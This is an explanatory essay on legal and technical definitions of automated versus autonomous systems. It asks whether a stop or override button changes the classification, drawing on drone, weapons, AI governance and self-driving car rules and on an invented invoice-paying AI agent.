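# Does the power to stop an AI system make it automated rather than autonomous?

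## What automated, autonomous and interruptible mean, and what depends on the label

An automated system carries out a task without continuous human input, as a dishwasher or an autopilot does. An autonomous system carries out a task without a person deciding or intervening. Laws and technical standards draw the line in different places. Under many of them, an automated system follows steps set in advance, while an autonomous one works out its own. Others use an ability-to-intervene test, which depends on whether anyone could interfere. For instance, a flight is autonomous under the European Union's drone rules only if the remote pilot cannot intervene. Under such a test, a machine with a working override or stop is automated, however much it decides for itself.

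A company might let an AI agent pay its suppliers. An AI agent is an AI model that is connected by software to tools such as e-mail, code or payments, and that plans and takes several steps towards a goal. This one reads incoming invoices, checks them against the orders, decides which to pay and sends the money without asking anyone first. An employee can stop it by pressing a button on a dashboard. The agent is autonomous under some definitions in use, because no person takes part in its decisions, and automated under others, because a person could stop it. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy*, found that people routinely invoke "autonomy" to show that the law has gaps but give surprisingly little attention to what it means.

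### Redirecting, overriding, vetoing, stopping

An intervention is any human act that changes what a running system does. The operator, meaning the person assigned to watch or direct the system, may be able to intervene in several ways. Redirecting changes the task while the work continues, as when an employee tells an invoice-paying agent to leave foreign suppliers until tomorrow. Overriding replaces one of the system's choices with a human one, such as changing a payment from 2,000 euros to 200. A veto blocks a single action before it happens without replacing it, and the agent moves on to the next invoice. A stop ends or suspends all of the system's activity. A system is interruptible if a person can stop or override it while it runs.

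A stop is cruder than an override. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case. Pressing it requires no permission or expertise, but it can only halt the escalator, not improve how it runs. Halting is usually enough, because people can still walk up or down a stationary escalator. It is then in a safe state, a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. Perez notes that an unwarranted press can still injure the people riding. A drone whose motors cut out in mid-air is much further from a safe state.

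Being able to intervene is also different from intervening. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The stop button was beside them, with the legally required marking and signs, but none of them pressed it. A transit employee eventually did, and the man died ten days later. The escalator was interruptible the whole time, but it lacked human involvement, meaning a person taking part. Under a test based only on the ability to intervene, it would count the same as an escalator with an attendant beside it.

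### In, on and out of the loop

One set of terms from the debate on armed robots classifies systems by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon acts only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, as Human Rights Watch defined it in 2012, the weapon selects targets and fires under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input. Human Rights Watch's term "fully autonomous weapon" also includes weapons that an operator can nominally override, if the supervision is so limited that the operator is in effect out of the loop. In a briefing, Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), the latter a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, pointed out that the US directive on such weapons uses "autonomous" even more broadly, to include weapons under human supervision.

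The same terms have since been applied to civilian software, with different boundaries. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue for AI applications, classifies the human as in the loop when the application cannot complete any task without a person's action or confirmation. The human is on the loop when the application can operate alone, or almost alone, under normal conditions, and out of the loop when it can operate alone under all conditions, including errors and surprises. These categories depend on what the application can do unaided, whereas those of Human Rights Watch depend on what the person can do to the machine. If an agent handles every error by itself but also has an attentive operator who can override it, the human is out of the loop under the guideline and on the loop under Human Rights Watch's scheme. A policy that uses "human on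 the loop" should therefore specify which definition applies.

### The ten levels

Engineers had graded automation more finely long before. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people steer remote undersea vehicles and their manipulators, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. The table follows the version in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard. The right-hand column adds what each level would mean for paying invoices.

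| Level | What the machine does | An invoice system at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | Pays and reports to nobody |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the user only if it finds that necessary | Pays and sends a notice only about payments it flags itself |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the user on request | Pays and keeps a log that the employee can open |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | Pays and posts every payment on a screen |
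| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then acts | Shows each payment for a minute, then pays unless someone refuses |
| 5 | Acts once the user approves | Prepares the transfer and waits for a click |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends paying; the employee makes the transfer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shortlists the invoices that look ready |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists every open invoice and what could happen to it |
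| 1 | Offers no assistance | None: the employee works from paper |

A system that gives a human limited time to veto its action is at level 6 of the ten. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) pairs the ten levels with degrees of autonomy and classes level 6 as "partial agent autonomy". MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a five-step scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995. A system that decides and acts while the human can only veto is fourth on that scale, just below full automation. On both scales, a system subject to a human veto ranks well above the bottom and already does most of the deciding.

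The table does not include the button on the employee's dashboard. Its levels differ in who chooses an action, whether a person can refuse it beforehand and what that person learns afterwards, so adding a stop button to a level 7 system leaves it at level 7. The button might matter only at level 10, where "without human intervention" can mean either that nobody does intervene or that nobody can. Much of the disagreement between legal definitions of autonomy is over these two readings.

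Later authors found a single scale of automation too simple. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A payment system could then rate high for reading invoices and low for deciding which to pay. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a one-dimensional scale assumes more automation means less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes, so that a system can score high on both. This seems right, and it allows for a highly automated agent that people can still steer, but it leaves open how much control people have if all they can do is stop the system.

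Frameworks for AI agents still build on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) identifies the scale as the origin of graduated levels and adopts the levels defined in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). In the 2025 paper, even the most autonomous kind of agent has an emergency off switch.

### What an AI agent consists of

Unlike an escalator, which has one motor, an AI agent is several pieces of software that may run on different machines with different owners. It helps to follow a single payment through them.

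The system is built around a language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot pay anyone. An ordinary program sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and the text of an invoice. The model's answer may contain a request in a fixed format, such as a call to the payment tool with an amount and account number. The program reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model produces an answer that marks the job as finished. The bank accepts the program's orders only because the program holds credentials, here a digital key. Any other program with a copy of the key can give the same orders.

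Many agents also use helper agents or scheduled jobs. The main program may hand parts of its work to helper agents, each with its own rounds of model and program. A scheduled job is an entry in a timetable, kept by an operating system or a cloud service, that starts a program at a set time whether or not anyone is there. Both can remain active after the program that created them has stopped.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent from a standalone language model mainly by its use of outside tools. They add that an agent plans, takes intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. They say the law regulates the model and the agent separately, often with a different company responsible for each. Control is similarly divided, since the model's supplier can cut off access to the model,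 the company can end the program, and the bank can refuse the key. Perez describes agents as assemblages of this sort and warns that stopping one part may leave the activity running elsewhere.

### The invoice agent

The company and its agent are invented, but the category is real. Nannini and colleagues list agents that extract data from invoices, check them against purchase orders, route them for approval and trigger payment. The invented agent does the same without the approval step.

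- It runs from 08:00 to 20:00 and makes 40 payments an hour, averaging 2,000 euros. That is 480 payments and 960,000 euros a day.
- It pays by instant transfer, which nobody can recall.
- One employee watches six such agents from 09:00 to 17:00. For the other four hours of the agent's day nobody is watching.
- A button on the employee's dashboard ends the agent's main process and nothing else. Two helper agents, the bank key and a queue of 12 submitted transfers lie outside it.

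On the ten-level scale, the agent belongs at level 7 or higher because it pays first and the employee learns of the payment afterwards, if at all. The loop terms fit the agent less well. Under Human Rights Watch's definition, it has a human on the loop at four in the afternoon and arguably none at six, even though its software hasn't changed.

### What the label can decide

The choice of word matters because under some rules it can determine whether a machine may operate at all or how far it may go unaided. The FAA's standard sets limits by level of automation, and for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. If that rule were applied to irreversible payments, the invoice agent would be limited to level 4, where it recommends transfers and the employee makes them.

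Supervision duties can also depend on the label. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* ties higher levels of autonomy to stricter governance controls, so a company can reduce its obligations by classifying its agent at a lower level. A test based on the ability to intervene makes this tempting, because a stop button could be enough to lower the level. This would not work under the EU's AI Act, which has no legal category of "agent" and whose definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic task is to list what the agent does, which systems it touches and whom it affects, rather than to classify its architecture. If the invoice agent began to assess the creditworthiness of individual customers, it would enter the Act's high-risk class even if its stop button stayed the same.

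A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot avoid liability in California by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The text in force on that date is section 1714.46, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and may still show that someone else was at fault.

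It is unclear how much this changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, calls the defence theoretical and finds no sign that anyone had used it in California. But Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried it. The committee's nearest example is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer a discount that did not exist. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

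The trade group TechNet feared strict liability (liability without regard to fault), but the committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. In May 2025 the committee was still quoting a reading under which the bill would rule out the argument that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the text later became narrower. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments of 2 September clarified the bill's effect on certain defences and evidence. The final text expressly keeps evidence on foreseeability. A company may not plead that its agent was autonomous, but it may try to prove that no careful company would have foreseen the harm.

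Section 1714.46 does not define "autonomously". The committee's analysis contrasts automated systems, which are pre-programmed and have predictable, narrow outcomes, with AI systems whose inputs do not determine their outputs in advance. In that sense, the invoice agent acts autonomously with or without its stop button. If it sent a supplier's money to a fraudster and the supplier sued in California, the company might try to avoid the bar by using the ability-to-intervene test. It would argue that the agent was merely automated because it could be stopped, and that the statute therefore does not apply. That argument would hurt the company, because it would have to tell the court that it could have stopped the payments, and the supplier's lawyer would presumably ask why it had not.

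## Find the rules that call a system autonomous only if nobody can intervene

A company that wanted to call its agent merely automated could borrow a definition from aviation, which has the plainest ones. In 2011 the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) published Circular 328 on unmanned aircraft. *Autonomous aircraft*, a glossary entry by Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, reproduces the circular's definition. An aircraft is autonomous if it is unmanned and "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight".

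ICAO's Circular 328, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2011), does not bind governments. It was meant to inform them of ICAO's emerging view on how unmanned aircraft could share airspace and airports with other traffic. An ICAO study group had concluded in 2009 that only aircraft with a remote pilot could join that traffic, so the circular needed a term for the aircraft it excluded. According to the passage that ANAC quotes, it excluded fully autonomous operations, free balloons and any other aircraft that nobody can manage in real time.

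A free balloon makes no decisions, but like a fully autonomous aircraft, it has no pilot who can respond when another plane comes near or a controller gives an instruction. That was what mattered in shared airspace, so the definition could sort traffic without any theory of machine decision-making.

The aviation press uses "autonomous" more loosely. AIN's *International Skies Open Wider with ICAO's Latest Drone Regulations* (2024) reported that ICAO's Council had agreed a policy for "autonomous aircraft" such as MightyFly's Cento, an uncrewed cargo plane. The same policy provides for remote pilot licences. If a licensed pilot can manage the Cento's flight from the ground, it is not autonomous under ICAO's 2011 definition.

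### The EU definition and the lost link

In the European Union, a similar definition is binding law. Article 2(17) of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an "autonomous operation" as one "during which an unmanned aircraft operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The consolidated text of May 2025 keeps this wording. The definition applies to the operation rather than the aircraft, so the same drone can make both autonomous and non-autonomous flights.

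Article 2 defines 35 terms but not "intervene". A pilot who can steer the drone can certainly intervene, but it is less clear whether a pilot who can only cut the motors can. ICAO's phrase, "the management of the flight", suggests something more than ending the flight. So does the official guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which refers to intervening "in the course of the aircraft". On that reading, a stop switch alone would not make a flight non-autonomous. The regulation does not settle the point, so anyone who uses its definition to call a machine with only a stop button non-autonomous is assuming that stopping the machine counts as intervening.

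The same guidance contrasts autonomous operation with automatic operation, in which the drone follows pre-programmed instructions while the pilot is "able to intervene at any time". A drone that plans its own route while the pilot can take over fits neither term. It is not autonomous under Article 2(17), because the pilot can intervene, and it is not automatic under the guidance, because nobody programmed the route. An AI agent with an effective override would also fit neither term.

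Taken literally, the definition would also make any drone autonomous when its radio link failed. EASA therefore exempts flight phases in which the pilot cannot intervene because of emergency procedures or a failed command-and-control connection. The exemption predates the regulation, since it appears in EASA's *Draft acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance material (GM)*, which accompanied the agency's 2018 opinion.

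The United Kingdom kept the EU definition and wrote its own guidance. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, a pre-programmed emergency procedure, such as a drone automatically returning home after losing its link, is not an autonomous operation. The EU exemption depends on why the pilot lost control, while the British one depends on what the drone does next. If a drone lost its link and worked out its own way home, the EU wording would seem to exempt it, but the British wording would not clearly do so.

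*Autonomy and Automation* (Shively, 2017), a NASA working paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft, shows why such an exemption was needed. ICAO's manual for these aircraft repeats the 2011 definition and adds that an autonomous operation is one in which the aircraft is "operating without pilot intervention in the management of the flight". The manual puts autonomous aircraft and their operations outside its scope, which was meant to exclude a future kind of aircraft. But an aircraft that has lost its radio link is also flying without pilot intervention, so lost-link flight falls outside the scope too, although six chapters of the manual discuss it.

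The ICAO manual's second definition is also wider than its first. The first covers only an aircraft that "does not allow" intervention, while the second, a flight "without pilot intervention", could include one in which the pilot had full control and saw no reason to use it. The manual thus mixes whether a human can intervene with whether one does, which can differ, as in the example of the escalator at Davis station.

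Shively proposed a second axis, the predictability of the software. Deterministic software always produces the same output from the same inputs. A system that runs on it counts as automation whether the pilot can intervene, the link has failed, or the designers gave the pilot no control, as they might for metering fuel to an engine. Nondeterministic software may produce different outputs from the same inputs. A system that runs on it is "human/autonomy teaming" while the pilot can intervene, and autonomous if the link fails or the designers did not provide for a pilot.

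Under this proposal, a lost link can turn human/autonomy teaming into autonomy, but it never makes an automated system autonomous. That seems better than a blanket exemption, because a drone following a fixed route home is much easier to predict than one choosing its own way. Shively also wanted the labels to apply to individual systems and phases of flight. An aircraft may navigate by itself while cruising, even though its pilot handles the radio throughout and lands it by hand, and a single label for the whole aircraft would hide these differences.

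### EASA's second criterion, and what it costs to be autonomous

EASA explains the difference differently for the public in *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020). There, an autonomous drone can fly safely without a pilot's intervention because artificial intelligence enables it to cope with unforeseen emergencies. An automatic drone flies a route its operator set beforehand, and the pilot has to take control if something happens that the drone wasn't programmed to handle.

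The public answer tests the drone's competence, since it depends on whether the drone needs the pilot to intervene, whereas Article 2(17) depends on whether the pilot can. The two tests give the same result for the simplest and the most advanced drones, but different results for those in between. The table applies both tests and Shively's proposal to five invented drones.

| Drone | Article 2(17), with EASA's guidance | EASA's public answer | Shively's proposal, for the navigation system |
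|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route; the pilot can take over | Automatic | Automatic | Automation |
| The same drone, flying home after its link fails | Not autonomous | Automatic | Automation |
| Fixed route; built without any pilot control | Autonomous | Neither | Automation |
| AI copes with emergencies; the pilot can take over | Neither | Autonomous | Human/autonomy teaming |
| AI copes with emergencies; built without any pilot control | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomy |

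The label affects permission to fly. The European Commission's regulation sorts drone operations into three categories by risk. An operator in the "open" category needs no authorisation or declaration, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and, with narrow exceptions, remain in the pilot's sight. In the "specific" category, the operator usually assesses the risks and applies to the national authority for authorisation. The "certified" category, which covers flights such as those that carry people, requires certificates for both the drone and its operator.

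EASA allows automatic drones in all three categories but keeps autonomous ones out of the open category, because they need a more thorough check against the technical requirements than that category's system can provide. The specific category has a tool flexible enough to do this. Classing a small drone as autonomous can therefore mean that its operator has to apply to an authority before flying it, rather than taking off at will. In the certified category, the classification can instead remove a requirement. EASA includes licensing the remote pilot among the safeguards that may put an operation in that category, "unless the UAS is fully autonomous" (UAS means unmanned aircraft system).

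The regulation and the public answer classify the fourth drone in the table differently. By the regulation's definition, its flights are not autonomous, so a ban on autonomous operations would not cover them. By the public answer, it is an autonomous drone and may not fly in the open category. Only the regulation is law, so the operator has the stronger formal argument. But EASA's reason for the ban applies fully to this drone, because a control link does not make the AI easier to verify.

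The legal definition looks more reasonable when read with the rest of the regulation. The open category's line-of-sight rule exists so that the pilot can steer the drone away from aircraft, people and obstacles. In the specific category, pilots need situational awareness and must be able to manage their workload and, where applicable, a handover. The person who can intervene is therefore trained, and the law puts them in a position to do so. Applying Article 2(17) alone to office software would leave out these requirements.

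### EASA's levels for AI

Besides its drone rules, EASA has been developing guidance on AI for all of aviation, with levels from 0 to 3. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 is "advanced automation". According to an account quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation trade press article, humans can override the AI's decisions at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. This split applies the same ability-to-intervene test within the top level.

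The latest version seems to set the boundary elsewhere. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI for comment and described Level 3 as covering operations in which the human end user is remotely present or not present. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, a person at Level 3A safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when it raises an alert, while no human is involved at Level 3B.

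The two accounts classify a system differently when it has a working override but nobody is near it, as would be the case for the invoice agent after five in the afternoon. The older account puts it at 3A because humans can override it, while the newer one puts it at 3B because no one is there. The newer account suits a safety regulator better, since an unattended override protects people only if someone happens to turn up.

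mefby describes two forms of oversight that the paper proposes for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person acts only when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" takes the place of the watchful human. A definition that depends on whether the remote pilot can intervene has no place for the second arrangement, in which a machine does the intervening.

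The agency's vocabulary has also shifted. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) described Level 3 as automated operations with "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention". A drone flight in which nobody can intervene is autonomous under the 2019 regulation, but under this description it would be a kind of automation. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough in itself, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

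None of this is binding at Level 3 yet. Proposed Issue 03 is a draft, and comments on it closed on 12 August 2026. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI dates from November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal is planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). For drones, the definition in Article 2(17) is still in force.

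### Singapore's category without an override

Singapore applied the test to AI in general. In 2020, its data protection commission published the second edition of the Model AI Governance Framework, which includes a "human-out-of-the-loop" category. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of how public bodies define AI agents, quotes the category's two conditions: there is "no human oversight over the execution of decisions", and the AI has "full control without the option of human override".

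The second condition makes this category narrower than Human Rights Watch's, which includes barely supervised weapons with a nominal override. Under the Singapore wording, a nominal override would keep a system out of the category even if nobody watched the system.

Osmond and Jego object that no AI system has "full control". They argue that what an agent can do depends on limits its developer writes into software, such as its instructions and its permissions to use other programs, and that a category defined by "full control" distracts regulators from these limits. Their complaint about the phrase is a little unfair, because "full control" can simply mean that no person can change the outcome, without implying that the machine has free will. But their point about permissions is sound. An agent that nobody can override, but that can pay only three approved suppliers, could do less damage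 than one that has an override and unlimited access to the bank account. The Singapore test puts the first agent in the category of greatest machine control and leaves the second out.

Their survey is dated 31 March 2026 but uses the 2020 edition of Singapore's framework, which does not define agentic AI. By then Singapore had a separate framework for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of 22 January, says the new framework builds on the 2020 one. IMDA, the authority responsible, updated it on 20 May, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

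It is unclear whether the new framework keeps the out-of-the-loop category. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four core dimensions: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and the responsibility of end users. The absence of an override is not one of them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains agentic AI by agents' ability to plan, reason and act on a user's behalf. Under that description, a stop button makes no difference to whether something is an agent. The new framework builds on the earlier one, so the old category may well survive, but it no longer seems to be the main way to identify a system that acts alone.

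Little depends on this in law. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law notes, while organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### China's five features

In weapons policy the same idea would help to decide what to ban. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) went to a group of government experts that meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It is a negotiating proposal without legal force. China suggested that governments divide autonomous weapons into an unacceptable class, which they would prohibit, and an acceptable one, which they would regulate. The basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon include these five:

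- **Lethality:** it has a sufficient lethal payload and the means to use it.
- **Autonomy:** there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
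- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what humans expect.

China lists the absence of intervention (its second feature) separately from the impossibility of stopping the weapon (its third), whereas aviation uses a single test. A weapon that people could stop but leave alone from launch to impact would have the second feature but not the third.

The ban China had in mind, modelled on an existing protocol against blinding laser weapons, would cover only weapons with all five features, so a weapon that lacks even one would fall outside it. Suppose a weapon kills whoever it meets, without supervision, and changes its own behaviour as it goes. If its manufacturer adds a radio-controlled off switch, someone can terminate the operation, and the ban would no longer cover the weapon, even though its targets and its learning are unchanged.

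In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, Gerald Mako criticises this feature of the proposal and calls the result a "remarkably narrow line". He writes that China kept requiring all five features throughout the expert group's 2025 sessions, and that this requirement excludes many capabilities China is itself developing. Weapons outside the class could still fail to tell civilians from combatants, especially in cluttered surroundings. Mako adds that it becomes harder to say which commander is responsible for a violation when a weapon has substantial autonomy and only what China calls "appropriate" human involvement.

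The criticism holds for the ban, but the off switch does not make the weapon acceptable in China's scheme either. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the principles of humanitarian law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. A weapon that kills regardless of its target fails the last condition. It would be neither banned nor approved. National governments would largely decide what happens to it, because China's scheme would let each country set the specific measures for regulated weapons.

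China argued for keeping the class small because the technology has civilian as well as military uses, and a wider definition would bring in more disagreements and make any outcome less likely. It said that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, because it plays no part in killing. Even in a weapon, China argued, autonomy at one stage between observing a target and attacking it need not lead to indiscriminate effects. It concluded that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and their right to use the technology peacefully.

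These are reasons to confine a ban to lethal weapons and to the autonomy involved in killing, but they do not explain why the ability to switch off an indiscriminate weapon should exempt it from the ban. The paper also does not specify how well the switch must work. China encourages more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution but not for termination, so an off switch that works only within a few kilometres, or only before the weapon has found a target, might count.

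## Find the rules under which an autonomous system can still have a stop

An off switch would take a weapon out of the class that China wants to ban. The same weapon would remain autonomous under US military policy, because it classifies weapons by who chooses the targets. Rules for cars, personal data and AI also mostly classify a system by something other than whether it can be stopped. Where lawmakers want a stop, they make it a separate requirement.

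The practical reason for this is that a lawmaker who wants dangerous autonomous systems to have a stop needs the duty to keep applying after a manufacturer fits one. If the stop took the system out of the class, the manufacturer could comply with that one duty and escape the class's other duties, such as testing or record-keeping.

### Weapons that an operator can override

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The January 2023 edition was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Service notes that the directive's definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

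The directive's glossary explicitly counts weapons with an override as autonomous. It calls them operator-supervised autonomous weapons, meaning that an operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. For example, a sailor may switch a ship's defensive gun to automatic, then watch as it finds and fires at incoming missiles, with the ability to halt it. The gun is autonomous because it needs no further input to fire. A homing missile that only pursues a target its operator has picked is semi-autonomous.

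Under the directive's glossary, the supervised gun is an autonomous weapon. A reader could conclude otherwise from the Congressional Research Service, which equates the directive's definition with "human out of the loop" and writes that the directive contrasts autonomous weapons with human-supervised ones.

The override does affect the approval process. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons, including those that defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against sudden attacks, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Without the override, the ship's gun would need both approvals. The directive also requires every autonomous weapon to have clear procedures for trained operators to switch its functions on and off.

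### The UN text of September 2026

The GGE on LAWS, the expert group to which China submitted its five features, ended up closer to the American approach. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can find, choose and attack targets "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks".

The phrase "in the execution of these tasks" limits what counts as intervention. An operator who sets the target parameters beforehand has not intervened, and the draft states that such a weapon is still covered. An operator who has a switch that could end the mission, but does not use it, has not intervened in those tasks either. Sari (2026) quotes another version from the group's chair, "without intervention by a human operating the system", which is less clear on this point.

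The draft mentions deactivation much later, in a list of measures governments should take to secure human judgement and control. They should ensure timely deactivation, a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or both. This does not guarantee that a person can stop the weapon, because one that switched itself off after an hour would satisfy the measure even if nobody could stop it sooner.

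The wording changed several times in 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report on 7 July, new suggestions from the chair about the definition on 31 August, and a revised draft on 3 September. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the definition, in paragraph 25, the foundation for all the provisions after it. Human judgement and control was a separate requirement, in paragraph 36.

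The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Earlier that day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how governments should read the definition. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that neither the weapon's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them.

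On that reading, a weapon that can fire by itself falls within the definition even if its crew normally approves every shot. The EU's drone rule instead depends on what the pilot can do. A weapon that can choose and attack targets alone, but that its operator can halt at any moment, is therefore autonomous under the UN definition but not by the drone rule's logic.

The chair also recorded what the group meant by a "specific group of targets", which seems to mark an exception to the definition. The people who plan or carry out the attack must have determined the targets themselves, for instance a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon works out which objects to attack, the weapon still falls within the definition. The United States distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in much the same way.

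In the final week, the draft still provided for the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, and Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended keeping that provision. Russia, the United States and others then insisted on changes, and the text lost its references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Deactivation is not among the listed losses, so the provision probably survived. Losing the reference to predictability may still weaken it, since an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has less chance of stopping it in time.

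The text is not binding, Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. A government can therefore accept that its weapon is autonomous and still decide for itself how well the stop has to work.

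Anews reported that the review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

### Cars with a driver, a supervisor or neither

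The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times, which seemed hard to reconcile with cars that steer themselves. Under Article 8(5bis), an amendment in force since March 2016, a driving system complies if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles or, failing that, if it "can be overridden or switched off by the driver".

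The article treats overriding a system and switching it off equally. Both bear on whether the system is lawful, not on whether it is automated or autonomous, and the article uses neither word. Since July 2022, Article 34bis has gone further by allowing an automated driving system to take the place of the driver if the system meets the country's technical rules and the country's legislation on use.

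Germany's Road Traffic Act uses "automated" and "autonomous" for different cars. A 2017 amendment allowed "highly or fully automated" driving functions, which by definition the driver can manually override or deactivate at any time. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over when the car prompts them to or when circumstances obviously require it.

A 2021 German act covers cars with an "autonomous driving function", which drive within an approved area without anyone at the wheel. The act still requires a technical supervisor, a human who can deactivate the car while it is running. It also defines a minimal-risk condition, in which the car has halted in as safe a place as possible and switched on its hazard lights.

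The supervisor has less power to override the car than to stop it. If a parked van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car halts and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor may approve. But if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must reject it and put itself into the minimal-risk condition.

If stopping counts as intervening, a test based on the ability to intervene would class the cars covered by Germany's 2017 and 2021 laws as both automated. German law instead separates them by whether someone is driving. That seems more useful after a crash, when a court has to know whose conduct to examine. The 2017 car has a driver, who may have failed to take over, while the 2021 car has only a supervisor, who must deactivate the driving function without delay when the car signals that this is necessary.

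Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". If a car drives itself while a woman in the driver's seat reads a newspaper, it is travelling autonomously, even though she could seize the wheel at any moment. The car would no longer be travelling autonomously if she watched the road, ready to steer.

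If the government has authorised the car for such journeys, the Act calls her the "user-in-charge" and generally protects her from prosecution for the way the car drives. She must still take control when the car formally demands it. A car can be authorised only if it can travel autonomously both safely and legally, so someone who falls asleep while using an ordinary lane-keeping system is still the driver and does not get this protection. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

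Monitoring is closer to what protects people than the mere ability to intervene. The escalator at Davis station had a working stop, but nobody was assigned to watch it. The British test still has a weakness, because a company might put someone in front of a screen and call it monitoring, even if that person is unlikely to notice anything.

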